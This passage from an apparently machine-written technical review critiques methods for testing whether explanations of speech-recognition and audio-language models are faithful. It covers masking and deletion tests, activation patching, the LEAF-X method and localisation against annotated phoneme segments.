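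| English recognition | Size (lower is better) | 29.71 | 47.85 | 36.92 |
| English to German | Deletion (lower is better) | 2.34 | 8.79 | 10.85 |
| English to German | Size (lower is better) | 29.28 | 48.53 | 43.89 |
| English to Spanish | Deletion (lower is better) | 2.45 | 9.03 | 13.01 |
| English to Spanish | Size (lower is better) | 29.47 | 46.00 | 43.04 |

Single-cell masking hides scattered cells of the spectrogram instead of patches. Bubble Noise covers the spectrogram with noise except for randomly placed ovals. SPES scores much better than both. Fucci and colleagues capped the word error rate at 100, so a deletion score of 92.54 is close to the maximum, which means the transcripts became almost useless after the model lost a small part of the spectrogram.

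Some of SPES's lead over Bubble Noise comes from extra computation. Bubble Noise is slow, so Fucci and colleagues gave it 1,000 masked copies instead of the 20,000 used for SPES. With 1,000 copies each, SPES still had the higher deletion score in recognition (75.22 or 79.71, depending on patch size, against 65.02), but its lead shrank to roughly half or less. With fine patches, its explanations were also less compact than Bubble Noise's (39.54 against 36.92).

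The size results are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a compact explanation can still be wrong. Rescaling the scores can also shrink an explanation without changing how it ranks the cells. For example, squaring all the scores turns 0.7 into 0.49 and 0.5 into 0.25, so fewer cells pass each threshold, but the deletion result stays the same because it depends only on the cells' order.

### What a masked recording sounds like to a model

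In all these tests, if masking part of the audio changes the output, we conclude that the model relied on that part. This is reasonable, but masking also puts something else in place of the speech it removes, and the model responds to both the removal and the replacement.

*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with removing parts of a text model's input, which it credits to Hase and colleagues. The altered input may be very different from anything in the training data, so the output may change because the replacement is unfamiliar, and the change may be weak evidence of how the model uses the original part.

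Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how badly this can distort the scores. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was intact, had lost its highlighted words, or consisted only of highlighted words, then wrapped it around an ordinary classifier. The classifier answered as usual when the text was intact. The wrapper set the probability of the original class to zero when the highlighted words were missing, and to one when only the highlighted words were present.

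On film reviews, adding the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of one explanation method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the explanations or the classifier's accuracy on the reviews. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues conclude that such measures are not fit to guide research on explanations.

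The experiment shows that comprehensiveness depends on how a model behaves on masked inputs, which can be unrelated to how it behaves on real ones. A speech model could also easily detect silenced speech, because microphone recordings almost never contain a run of exact zeros. Even a model that wasn't designed to exploit this will get high comprehensiveness scores for almost any explanation if its predictions degrade whenever the sound cuts out.

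### Silence, noise, cutting and generated audio

Nobody has found a neutral replacement for the removed audio. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the meaning of a feature's "absence" as a choice built into each method, and ask researchers to report it.

García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested three replacements on 1,100 clips and three classifiers that recognise 527 kinds of sound, such as speech, rain or a dog. They began by masking entire clips. If a replacement carried no information, the classifiers would have no reason to name any sound. Instead, they identified the replacement:

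| Replacement for the whole clip | Transformer classifier | Convolutional classifier, no masks in training | Convolutional classifier, masks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Silence (0.608) | Silence (0.327) | Music (0.187) |
| Average energy at each frequency | Mains hum (0.691) | Buzzer (0.216) | Sine wave (0.512) |
| Random noise | White noise (0.466) | White noise (0.342) | Static (0.229) |

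The number in brackets is the average confidence in the most common top answer. These classifiers treat both silence and a steady hum as kinds of sound.

García-Peguinho and colleagues then masked parts of each clip. They treated the 527 output scores as a point in space and drew a straight line from the point for the fully masked clip to the point for the intact one. For partly masked clips, 41% to 77% of the movement was perpendicular to this line, so restoring audio did more than bring back the original prediction. Methods such as LIME track only one class, so they cannot detect this sideways movement.

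Some sideways movement is expected even without distortion. If a clip contains a dog and rain, masking only the dog should move the output towards *rain*, which may well be off the line. But for two of the three classifiers, the main sideways direction depended on the replacement and, on average, stayed much the same regardless of how much of the clip was masked, which suggests that the replacement caused a good part of the movement. These were general sound classifiers, so the percentages may not carry over to an intent model, but there is no reason to think that silence is neutral for speech models either.

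Each option has its own cost for speech:

- **Silence** keeps the timing of the other words but adds gaps with hard edges. A gap can sound like a pause or the end of a sentence.
- **Cutting** leaves no gap, but it joins sounds that were never adjacent and shortens the recording, which is why Pastor and colleagues rejected it.
- **Noise** avoids exact zeros, but a model may treat it as evidence of a bad line. It suits a model trained on noisy speech. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (2025) used noise for that reason, because the detector's training had included it.
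- **Generated audio** sounds natural but adds new content. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which fills gaps in music with either silence or generated sound, one prompt for a gap in a piano recording asks for a melody that moves into a solo clarinet. The equivalent in speech would be filling the gap left by "bedroom" with "kitchen".

The model under test can also supply the replacement audio. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a model that reconstructs machine sounds and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. The test replaces the suspicious frames with the model's reconstructions, which resemble normal sound. Classifiers and most speech recognisers do not produce reconstructions, so this method is less useful for them.

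### When the output does not change

If masking a part leaves the output unchanged, that doesn't reliably show that the model ignored the part either. Speech is redundant, so the model may have been using that part and still have found the same information elsewhere once it was masked, as in the command that states the room twice.

*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) masked random portions of recordings and asked two audio language models questions about them. The models' accuracy and consistency stayed stable until about 60% of the audio was masked, then fell sharply. An explanation that correctly identified a tenth of the recording as important could therefore get a comprehensiveness score near zero, because the model would recover the same information from the rest.

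Spectrograms are redundant at a much finer scale too. For single-cell masking, Fucci and colleagues got the best results by hiding 70% of the cells at a time. They think the model can recover scattered cells even when a large share is missing. Masking whole patches makes recovery harder, which is probably one reason SPES scored so much better.

Redundancy is also a reason to use the two measures together. Low comprehensiveness alone could mean either that the explanation is bad or that the audio contains a second cue, such as another mention of the room. If sufficiency is good, a researcher has reason to look for that second cue.

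### How much it means to beat random scores

A random explainer is a useful control for the general damage that masking causes. If a model performs badly whenever its input contains silence, random masking will lower its performance too. On ITALIC, masking random words lowered the probability by 0.325, so good explanations don't account for all of LIME's 0.723 drop.

Random scores do surprisingly well on short commands, because a random choice among five words often picks an important one. In "Turn up the bedroom heat", silencing one word at random would lower the probability of *bedroom* by 0.283 on average.

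Still, random scores are easy to beat. The label-matching program would do so without using the model, and for *bedroom* it would tie with leave-one-out. Beating random scores therefore shows that an explanation finds influential words, but an explainer could find them from a knowledge of English alone.

Important words also tend to last longer than random ones, as "bedroom" does compared with "the". Masking the top-ranked word therefore usually silences more audio than masking a random word, which could explain some of the gap between LIME and the random explainer. A fairer control would mask randomly chosen audio of the same total duration, preferably as whole words.

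Other studies use stricter comparisons. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* masks the highest-ranked moments in one test and the same number of lowest-ranked moments in another. If the ranking is faithful, errors should rise in the first test and stay low in the second. Both tests use the same amount of noise, so noise alone cannot explain a difference in errors.

*What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) keeps the mask the same and compares its effect on different sounds. The study asked audio language models to describe recordings and used an attribution method to find the region of the spectrogram behind each sound they mentioned. Deleting that region lowered the sound's log-probability by 0.925 on average, which typically reduced its probability to about 40% of the original value. The same deletions also lowered the log-probability of the other sounds in the description by 0.562,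 which reduced their probability to about 57%. More than half of the effect on the log scale was therefore not specific to the sound that the region was supposed to explain, though without this control all of it would have looked like evidence for the explanation. This is partly because sounds overlap and partly because the masks were large, covering 26% of the spectrogram on average and removing 37% of its energy.

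Researchers could run a similar test on spoken commands. They would mask the word that an explanation ranks highest for the location, then check whether the model's predicted location changes while its predicted action and object stay the same.

### Using the same masks to explain and to test

Leave-one-out scores each word by silencing it and recording the fall in the model's probability. Comprehensiveness uses the same measurement to test an explanation. When the test masks only the top-ranked word, no method can score higher than leave-one-out, because leave-one-out ranks first the word whose removal causes the largest fall.

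1. Leave-one-out ranks first the word w with the highest score, r(w).
2. If any method ranks a word w first, its one-word comprehensiveness is f(y=k | x) − f(y=k | x without w), which is the leave-one-out formula for r(w).
3. No word has a higher r than the one leave-one-out ranks first, so no method can score higher than leave-one-out.

In the command example, leave-one-out ranks "up" first for *increase* and scores 0.545, while a method that ranked "the" first would score 0.260. No other method can score higher than leave-one-out on any model or recording if the explanation and the test use the same word boundaries and the same replacement. The test cannot show that silence was a bad replacement, because any odd reaction the model has to silence raises both the explanation's score and the test result.

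The guarantee no longer holds when the test masks two or more words. If a command names the room twice, leave-one-out may rank some other word first. LIME silences both mentions together in some of its copies of the audio, so it can detect their effect. This may be why LIME usually scored slightly better in Pastor and colleagues' results, which average over progressively larger masks. But LIME, like the test, silences word segments, so the test still favours it over a gradient method, which never silences anything.

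Pastor and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section an "intrinsic connection" between their explanation methods and their measures, since both rely on masking, but say that the relative comparison of the methods still holds. That is fair for comparing LIME with random scores, but less clear for comparing LIME with leave-one-out, because the number of masked words can determine which method scores better.

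*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a model that detects machine faults from sound. The researchers removed one frequency band at a time and checked whether the bands that changed the output most were those the explanations had scored highest. Scores from occlusion, which masks small regions of the spectrogram, had a rank correlation of 0.884 with the changes in output, while scores from three gradient-based methods had correlations between 0.400 and 0.536. Buck and colleagues call occlusion the most faithful of the four, but add that its result is partly expected because the test works in the same way as the method.

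SPES has a version of the same problem. It produces explanations by setting parts of the spectrogram to their average energy, and the deletion test makes the same replacement. Bubble Noise produces them by adding noise, so the test measures how well its explanations predict the effect of a replacement it never used. Fucci and colleagues also chose SPES's settings by their deletion scores on separate validation data. Across the settings they tried for masking the spectrogram, those scores ranged from 78.55 to 95.37. They tuned the rival methods by the same measure, so the tuning did not give SPES an unfair advantage, but they had still optimised SPES for the test on which it scored 92.54.

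### Familiar masks, retraining and varied replacements

The best way to address the worry about unfamiliar inputs is to use masks that were part of the model's training. Fucci and colleagues trained their models with SpecAugment, a common technique that blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency so that the model learns to handle missing information. SPES and its deletion test use the same replacement value as SpecAugment, so that value had appeared many times in training. Pastor and colleagues report no comparable training for the models they explained.

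García-Peguinho and colleagues' results suggest that this helps only partly. They compared two versions of one classifier that differed only in whether they were trained with SpecAugment. When zeros replaced the removed parts, SpecAugment roughly halved the variation in sideways movement within a clip, from 14.6 to 7.5. With average energy or noise, it made little difference. Even with SpecAugment, most of the movement was still sideways, and the classifier's top answer for a completely blank clip was music. The shape of the masks also matters. SpecAugment removes whole bands and stretches, while SPES removes hundreds of small irregular patches, so its masked spectrograms may still differ from what the model was trained on.

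Another remedy is to retrain. Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-ranked parts from all the training and test data, training a new model on what is left, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. The masked inputs then resemble the new model's training data. But Hsia and colleagues object that this tests a different model from the one being explained. The new model might learn to use cues that the original ignored. Hase and colleagues instead add randomly masked examples to the original training data, which is close to what SpecAugment does. This has to be done before training ends, so it can't be used on a finished model that someone else has released.

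Some researchers draw weaker conclusions from these tests. *Listening with Attention* (2026) tests explanations of speech recognition with deletion and its reverse, insertion, which starts from masked audio and restores the highest-ranked frames first. It presents the resulting curves as "complementary proxy evidence", not as proof that the model needed only those frames. This caution is sensible for masking tests in general. Researchers who want more direct evidence of what a model computes can also alter its internal activity.

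An easier improvement is to compute the explanation with one replacement for the removed audio and test it with several. If word scores calculated with silence also predict what happens when noise or average energy replaces the same words, the scores probably don't result from the model reacting peculiarly to silence. Leave-one-out would also no longer be guaranteed to score best, because the test would not just repeat the measurements it is based on. Pastor and colleagues left other masking strategies for future work, and Fucci and colleagues used a single replacement in their deletion test, so neither study shows whether its ranking of methods would hold under such a test.

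## Testing faithfulness by changing the model's internal activity

Masking "bedroom" shows that a model's prediction depends on the sound of that word, but not how the model uses the sound. The network might turn it into something like text and then infer the room, or it might match the sound directly to a label. Silencing the word would ruin the prediction in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers switch off or replace one component inside the network, leave the rest alone, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For example, if a model works through an internal transcript, destroying that transcript should ruin the prediction even though the audio is intact.

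The component can be a whole layer, a single attention head, or an activation, which is the list of numbers a layer holds for one position in the input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists the usual replacements: zeros, an average over many inputs, the activation from one other input, or the activation from a noisy copy of the same input. Inserting an activation recorded in another run is called activation patching. Any of these replacements may have its own effect on the model's output, as silence in a recording can.

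### Why attention weights are weak evidence

In a Transformer, each position updates itself with a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from other positions. The weights in this sum are called attention weights. In a recogniser with an encoder and a decoder, cross-attention weights connect each output token to the encoder's frames, so they seem to show where the model found each word. They are also quick to collect. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) transcribed their test recordings and collected the weights in a few minutes. Explaining the same output with SPES took about 27 hours for their smallest model and six to eight days for their largest.

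A large attention weight on a very small value vector contributes little. The encoder also mixes information between frames before the decoder receives them, so a decoder that attends to the fiftieth frame may be using sound from other moments.

Papi and colleagues compared cross-attention with SPES scores for recognition and translation in English and Italian. Cross-attention averaged over all heads and layers had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 with the SPES scores. The correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.75 when they scored the encoder's output frames instead of the original audio, which removes the effect of mixing. They conclude that attention captures about half of what matters in the input, but a correlation doesn't measure that proportion. The squared correlation is the proportion of variation the two sets of scores share, which is only 24% to 40% for the original audio. SPES is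 also an imperfect reference, as they acknowledge.

Their deletion test compares the methods more directly. On English speech recognition, where higher is better, attention scored 41.2. SPES scored 52.9 when reduced to one score per moment and 91.3 when it kept separate scores for each frequency. Most of the gap between attention and full SPES maps therefore comes from frequency information, which attention weights can't represent because they vary only over time.

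### Removing one word's contribution

Value zeroing tests whether one word influences the representation of another, which attention weights only suggest. Researchers set the first word's value vectors to zero inside a layer and measure how much the second word's representation changes. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied the method to French homophones in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a recogniser transcribing "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books") has to get the plural from "les".

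The experiments used 1,000 recordings that every model had transcribed correctly. In a wav2vec 2.0 model, zeroing the cue word had its largest effects in the middle layers, where a simple classifier could also detect whether the noun was singular or plural. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and not very informative. In Whisper, the encoder made little use of the cue, but the decoder relied heavily on the written "les" in its own transcript.

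Mohebbi and colleagues checked this by changing the inputs. Silencing the cue word in the audio hardly affected Whisper's confidence in the noun, while blanking it in the decoder's text lowered that confidence sharply. Whisper needs "les" to write the plural, but it gets the word from the decoder's text, which the researchers held fixed while they silenced the audio. Someone who had masked only the audio would have wrongly concluded that Whisper doesn't need the word.

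### How LEAF-X builds an explanation

*Listening with Attention* introduced LEAF-X, which tries to turn attention into a more faithful explanation. It gives every moment of the audio a score for each output token, in four steps:

1. **Weight the heads by entropy.** Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention: H = −Σ a_t log a_t, where a_t is the weight on frame t. With T frames, the head's own weight is (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ), where τ is a setting that controls how strongly the method favours focused heads. At τ = 1, a head that attends to a single frame gets 1, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 10 of 100 frames gets 0.5, and a head that attends evenly to all of them gets 0. LEAF-X then averages the heads in each layer using these weights.
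2. **Combine the layers.** A procedure called attention rollout carries the scores from the first layer through each later one, so that the result reflects the whole stack.
3. **Scale by gradients.** LEAF-X multiplies each attention weight by the size of the slope of the token's log-probability with respect to that weight. This reduces the influence of attention that makes little difference to the output. The first two steps then use the scaled weights.
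4. **Reweight the layers.** LEAF-X bypasses each layer's connection to the audio in turn and records the increase in the token's loss (its negative log-probability). Each layer's share of the final explanation is proportional to that increase, and decreases count as zero. If bypassing three layers changes the loss by 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, their shares are two thirds, one third and nothing.

A head can be focused without being influential. Some heads put most of their attention on the first or last position whatever the input, and the entropy step would give them high scores. Scaling by gradients should correct for this, but it uses absolute values, so a frame that made the token less likely can score as highly as one that made it more likely.

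Only the fourth step changes the model's activity, and it tests layers rather than moments in the audio. A rise in loss shows that a layer's access to the audio mattered, but not that the layer used the frames LEAF-X highlights. LEAF-X also converts frame positions directly into times, so the encoder's mixing of information across frames remains a problem. The fourth step also requires up to 32 extra runs per token for Whisper-large-v3.

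### LEAF-X's results and what they hide

*Listening with Attention* tests LEAF-X on Whisper-large-v3, using audiobook recordings, and on Canary-Qwen-2.5B, a language model with an attached speech encoder, using TED talk recordings. It compares LEAF-X with other methods, including SHAP, which averages each part's contribution over many combinations of the other parts, and SaCo, which combines attention with gradients. In each cell below, the first figure is for Whisper and the second for Canary-Qwen.

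| Method | D-AOPC (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| SHAP | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
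| Raw attention | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| SaCo | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.78 / 0.76 |

D-AOPC summarises a deletion test. Infidelity is the squared error in predicting the effect of random changes to the audio from the scores. Localisation measures how much the explanation overlaps with the word's aligned position, sparsity is the share of the total score that falls on the top frames, and stability is how similar the explanation stays after slight noise or a small shift in time.

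LEAF-X beats LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on every measure for both models. Its lead over SaCo is much smaller. On Whisper, that lead is 0.06 for D-AOPC and 0.05 for infidelity, while the estimated standard deviation between runs is 0.03 to 0.07 for both measures.

The definition of D-AOPC also contradicts its label. The appendix to *Listening with Attention* defines the quantity behind it as

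drop(k) = log p(token | full audio) − log p(token | audio without the top k frames)

Higher values should be better, as with comprehensiveness, but the paper treats lower values as better because they supposedly indicate faster degradation. That would be right if the reported figure measured the remaining log-probability, or if the normalisation reversed the scale, but the paper mentions neither. Taken literally, the formula would make LIME the most faithful method in the table and LEAF-X the least. It is more likely that the description is wrong, because infidelity, for which lower is clearly better, ranks the methods in the same order as the paper's reading does.

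The paper also normalises all these scores with the formula (x − min) / (max − min) but does not give the minimum and maximum, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were. If two methods lowered the log-probability by 2.0 and 2.2, and the minimum was 1.9 and the maximum 2.3, their normalised scores would be 0.25 and 0.75. The paper's headline figure of 32% better faithfulness has the same weakness, since it depends on where the normalisation put zero.

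In ablations on Whisper, LEAF-X's D-AOPC worsened from 0.45 to 0.57 without entropy weighting, 0.54 with one layer instead of rollout, 0.50 without gradients, and 0.48 without the reweighting of layers. Without entropy weighting, LEAF-X did about as well as raw attention. Reweighting layers, the only step that intervenes in the model, made the smallest difference, and that difference of 0.03 is no more than the variation between runs.

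*Listening with Attention* suggests that medical transcribers could use the explanations to check drug names against the audio. But it includes no user study, which it lists as a limitation, so it provides no evidence that people would find the explanations convincing or helpful.

### Tracing behaviour to layers and heads

Other researchers use interventions to find the source of a particular behaviour. Whisper, for example, sometimes writes the same words over and over. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) collected 102 recordings that tend to trigger this repetition. They altered the decoder's components one at a time, either setting their outputs to zero or patching in outputs from a clean recording. Patching cross-attention stopped the repetition in 76% of cases when done in layer 23, and in another 13% when done in layer 18. Changing self-attention or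 the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. Changing just one of the decoder's 640 heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%.

Glazer and colleagues also studied sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of 700 cases. The researchers replaced the activations of one component at a time with activations from white noise, and recovered the spoken word in 136 of the 153. Patching the encoder fixed 130 cases and patching the decoder fixed 126, so at least 120 could be fixed by patching either one. They conclude that expectations about meaning influence the encoder as well as the decoder.

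This evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. With 32 layers in the encoder and 32 in the decoder, the researchers had many chances to find a patch that would change a close decision. They also patched only sentences that Whisper had got wrong, so disruption could hardly make the transcripts worse. Applying the same patches to correctly transcribed sentences would show how often they turn a right word into a wrong one.

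Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, used patching to find where models combine sound with text. They ran each model on a recording and on silence of the same length, then ran it on silence again with some activations restored from the first run:

recovery rate = (P_patched − P_silence) / (P_clean − P_silence)

If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 with the recording, 0.5 with silence and 0.8 after patching, the patch has recovered 75% of the difference. When Chen and colleagues restored the text positions one layer at a time, recovery in two Qwen models stayed near zero until about layer 18. It rose gradually in the DeSTA models and peaked earlier in Voxtral. Audio information about a speaker's gender or emotion therefore seems to reach the text positions late in the Qwen models.

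Recovery was always highest at the last token of the prompt, which Chen and colleagues call a bottleneck. This is partly guaranteed because the model computes its answer from that position, so restoring the final layer's activity there must bring back the original answer. The layer at which recovery begins is therefore more informative.

An intervention can also make a model's answers depend on internal information that normally does not affect them. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, played audio language models the same words spoken as questions and as statements. The internal activity of one model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, separated the two perfectly, yet the model always answered "statement". The researchers then took the difference between the average activations for questions and for statements, and added multiples of it to the model's activity. This shifted the answers towards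 "question".

This shows that the information was present and could affect the answer, but an explanation that attributed the original answers to intonation would have been unfaithful. Across four models, the same technique shifted the output in the predicted direction in all 18 tested combinations of model and contrast. At high enough strength, however, it also changed the answers for some recordings of the opposite class.

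### Do speech language models work from an internal transcript?

In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) tested whether speech language models behave like a cascade, in which a speech recogniser passes its transcript to a text model. Earlier comparisons often used a different text model in the cascade than in the speech model, so it was unclear whether differences came from how the systems handled audio or how they reasoned. Billa therefore paired Whisper with the text model contained in each openly available speech model.

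One of them, Ultravox, closely matched its cascade. When the two systems classified news by topic, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for Qwen2-Audio, with a kappa of 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks that should be solvable from a transcript alone.

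Two models can give the same answers through different processes, so Billa also looked inside the two models. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which words they would produce. In Ultravox, 34% of the tokens found this way in the last layer appeared in the true transcript. For one recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the method produced "the House of Commons in July".

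Billa gave these rough transcripts to a separate copy of Ultravox's text model. On news topics, the copy's answers agreed with Ultravox's at a kappa of 0.94. On sentiment, kappa fell to 0.14 and the copy's accuracy was 51.3%, about the level of guessing. The transcripts were enough to identify a topic, which takes only a few keywords, but this doesn't show that Ultravox itself used their text.

To test whether the models need the text, Billa used LEACE, which removes the directions in a model's activations that a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen property. The main test removed 159 dimensions that predicted the first word of the transcript. A control removed 159 random dimensions, and another test removed two dimensions that predicted pitch and energy. Billa applied each change at nine layers at once, including while the model was writing its answer. The table gives Ultravox's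 accuracy in percent.

| Information removed | News topic | Sentiment | Commonsense questions | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 86.1 | 70.4 | 40.8 |
| Text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Random | 78.9 | 84.6 | 58.6 | 18.9 |
| Pitch and energy | 70.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.7 |
| *Expected from guessing* | 25 | 50 | 20 | 14 |

Qwen2-Audio also fell to 0.0% on every task when Billa removed the text directions. Removing random directions did far less damage, so Billa concludes that both models depend on internal text.

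But a model that could still answer without being able to tell what the speaker had said would get about half of the sentiment questions right, so the scores of zero suggest that the model stopped giving usable answers. The answers are text too, so removing text directions while the model writes could destroy its ability to write them. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), blocking attention to the labels of worked examples in the prompt similarly drove accuracy on emotion recognition to near zero. The paper's explanation is that the models use those labels to learn which answers to give and in what format.

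The random control is inconclusive because directions chosen at random from about 4,000 may carry little information. The control still lowered Ultravox's accuracy by 12 percentage points on commonsense questions and by more than half on emotion. A stronger control would apply the text erasure while the model answers typed questions. If accuracy also fell to zero there, the collapse would not be specific evidence of an internal transcript of speech.

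Narrower erasures gave mixed results. Removing the directions that predicted individual characters lowered Ultravox's accuracy to 63.8% on sentiment, which is still above chance, and to 9.0% on news topics. The combined evidence makes it likely that Ultravox builds something like a transcript, but it is less certain how much its answers depend on that transcript.

### Backup routes and combinations

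Changing one component at a time can miss components that do the same job, just as leave-one-out can miss a room that a speaker names twice. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that the direction of patching matters in such cases. Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry the information that someone said "bedroom":

| How the heads work | Switch off A while the model hears the command | Restore A while the model hears silence |
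|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | No change | The answer returns |
| The model needs both | The answer is lost | No change |

Researchers who only switch heads off would wrongly dismiss both heads in the first case, and those who only restore heads would wrongly dismiss both in the second. Running both tests, and then changing the two heads together, would distinguish the cases. However, the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of heads, and Whisper's 640 decoder heads form 204,480 pairs.

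The fourth step of LEAF-X has this problem because it bypasses one layer at a time. If two layers retrieve the same sound, bypassing either one may barely raise the loss, so both receive too little weight. Whisper's repetitions may be an example of the second case. Changing either cross-attention in layer 23 or one head in layer 18 often stopped them, as one would expect if a loop needs both.

One way to limit how much neighbouring layers can compensate for a blocked connection is to block it across several layers at once. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) does this by preventing chosen positions from attending to others. It separately blocks the paths from audio to answer, from audio to prompt, and from prompt to answer. *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs* (2026) uses the same technique to test whether the listed answer options need access to the audio. Blocking several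 layers also moves the model further from its normal activity, so a wrong answer may result from damage to the model rather than from the loss of information carried by that path.

*Direct or Mediated?* also cautions that the method is reliable only if the model does well on the unaltered examples, and mainly uses examples the model answers correctly. Chen and colleagues and Mohebbi and colleagues likewise left out recordings the models got wrong. Their findings describe how these models reach correct answers and may not hold for their mistakes.

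## Comparing explanations with annotated speech

A localisation test compares an explanation with an answer worked out beforehand, without disturbing the model as masking and patching do. Researchers take a word from the transcript, look up when the speaker said it, and check whether the explanation's highest scores fall in that stretch of audio. The times come from human annotators or from forced alignment.

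Comparing explanations with annotated speech avoids the need to choose a replacement for removed audio, and it gives a simple percentage of correct answers. Without annotations to compare against, researchers had less evidence for judging explanations. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, judged explanations by their size and by how similar they were across different recognisers. One method reached 98% similarity, but its explanations included 92% of the audio frames on average, so they were almost bound to be similar.

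### Finding a phoneme in its own segment

The same three researchers then ran a localisation test in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023). They used TIMIT, a collection of read American English in which linguists marked the start and end of every phoneme. They explained a phoneme recogniser rather than a word recogniser because a recognised word may come from language patterns the system has learned rather than from the sound at that point. They chose the sentence "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", which all 630 TIMIT speakers read.

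LIME needs a single number to predict, but a recogniser produces a sequence. For each masked copy, Wu and colleagues therefore aligned the new transcript with the original one and recorded a 1 if the phoneme in question had survived and a 0 if it had not. LIME's linear model then predicted this number from the segments that were still audible. They compared three versions:

- LIME masks the linguists' segments anywhere in the recording.
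- LIME-WS masks the same segments, but only within a short window.
- LIME-TS also uses a window, but divides the audio into equal slices of 70 milliseconds.

The table gives the share of phonemes whose annotated segment appeared among the highest-ranked ones. The figures in brackets are for a random ranking.

| Annotated segment is in | LIME | LIME-WS | LIME-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top one | 40% (0%) | 49% (3%) | 86% (3%) |
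| the top three | 62% (6%) | 76% (9%) | 96% (12%) |
| the top five | 67% (13%) | 83% (15%) | 97% (16%) |

Wu and colleagues conclude that LIME-TS is the most reliable of the three methods. All of them are far better than chance, but the set-up may account for some of the difference between them.

The window can raise the score in two ways. It avoids copies in which distant masks had no bearing on the phoneme, so the linear model has less noise to fit, as Wu and colleagues intended. If the method considers only masks near the phoneme, the window also rules out most of the wrong answers in advance. Three random picks from the sentence's roughly 35 segments would include the right one about 9% of the time, compared with 30% for three picks from a window of ten segments around the phoneme. A fair random baseline for the windowed methods would pick from the same window, and the figures in brackets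 are too low to have come from such a baseline.

LIME-TS also benefits from the way hits were counted. Its slices do not line up with the linguists' segments, and nearly 40% of the annotated segments overlap more than one slice. Wu and colleagues counted a hit if *any* overlapping slice ranked high enough, which they acknowledge makes high scores easier to reach. If a "d" covers the last 20 milliseconds of one slice and the first 20 of the next, either slice counts as correct, although 50 of its 70 milliseconds belong to a neighbouring sound. The extra targets raise a random ranking's top-three score only from 9% to 12%, but they help a method much more if its mistakes are mostly off by one segment. Measuring how much of the annotated time the top-ranked audio covers would have treated LIME-WS and LIME-TS equally.

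The scores were also lower for women than for men. With plain LIME, the top segment was correct for 35% of women's phonemes and 42% of men's. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the recogniser's training data, which were 70% male, and say that the methods are therefore better at finding the right segment for men. The explanations may also have been equally good for both groups, with the recogniser relying more on neighbouring sounds when the speaker was a woman. The test cannot distinguish these cases because it compares the explanation only with the annotation, not with what the recogniser used.

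In one of their examples, the recogniser often wrote "uw" for the "er" sound in "your". In explanations of this error for women, the segments that most often ranked highest were the "d" of "dark", the brief closure before it and the vowel after it. All three come after the sound that the recogniser got wrong. Wu and colleagues treat this as useful information for improving the recogniser, but an explanation that pointed to "dark" for a sound in "your" would fail their own localisation test.

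### Word times and speech sounds

Fucci and colleagues ran a looser version of the test with SPES, their method of masking patches of a spectrogram. They used the forced aligner Gentle to find each word's boundaries, then compared the average score inside those boundaries with the average outside. The average was higher inside (p < 0.01).

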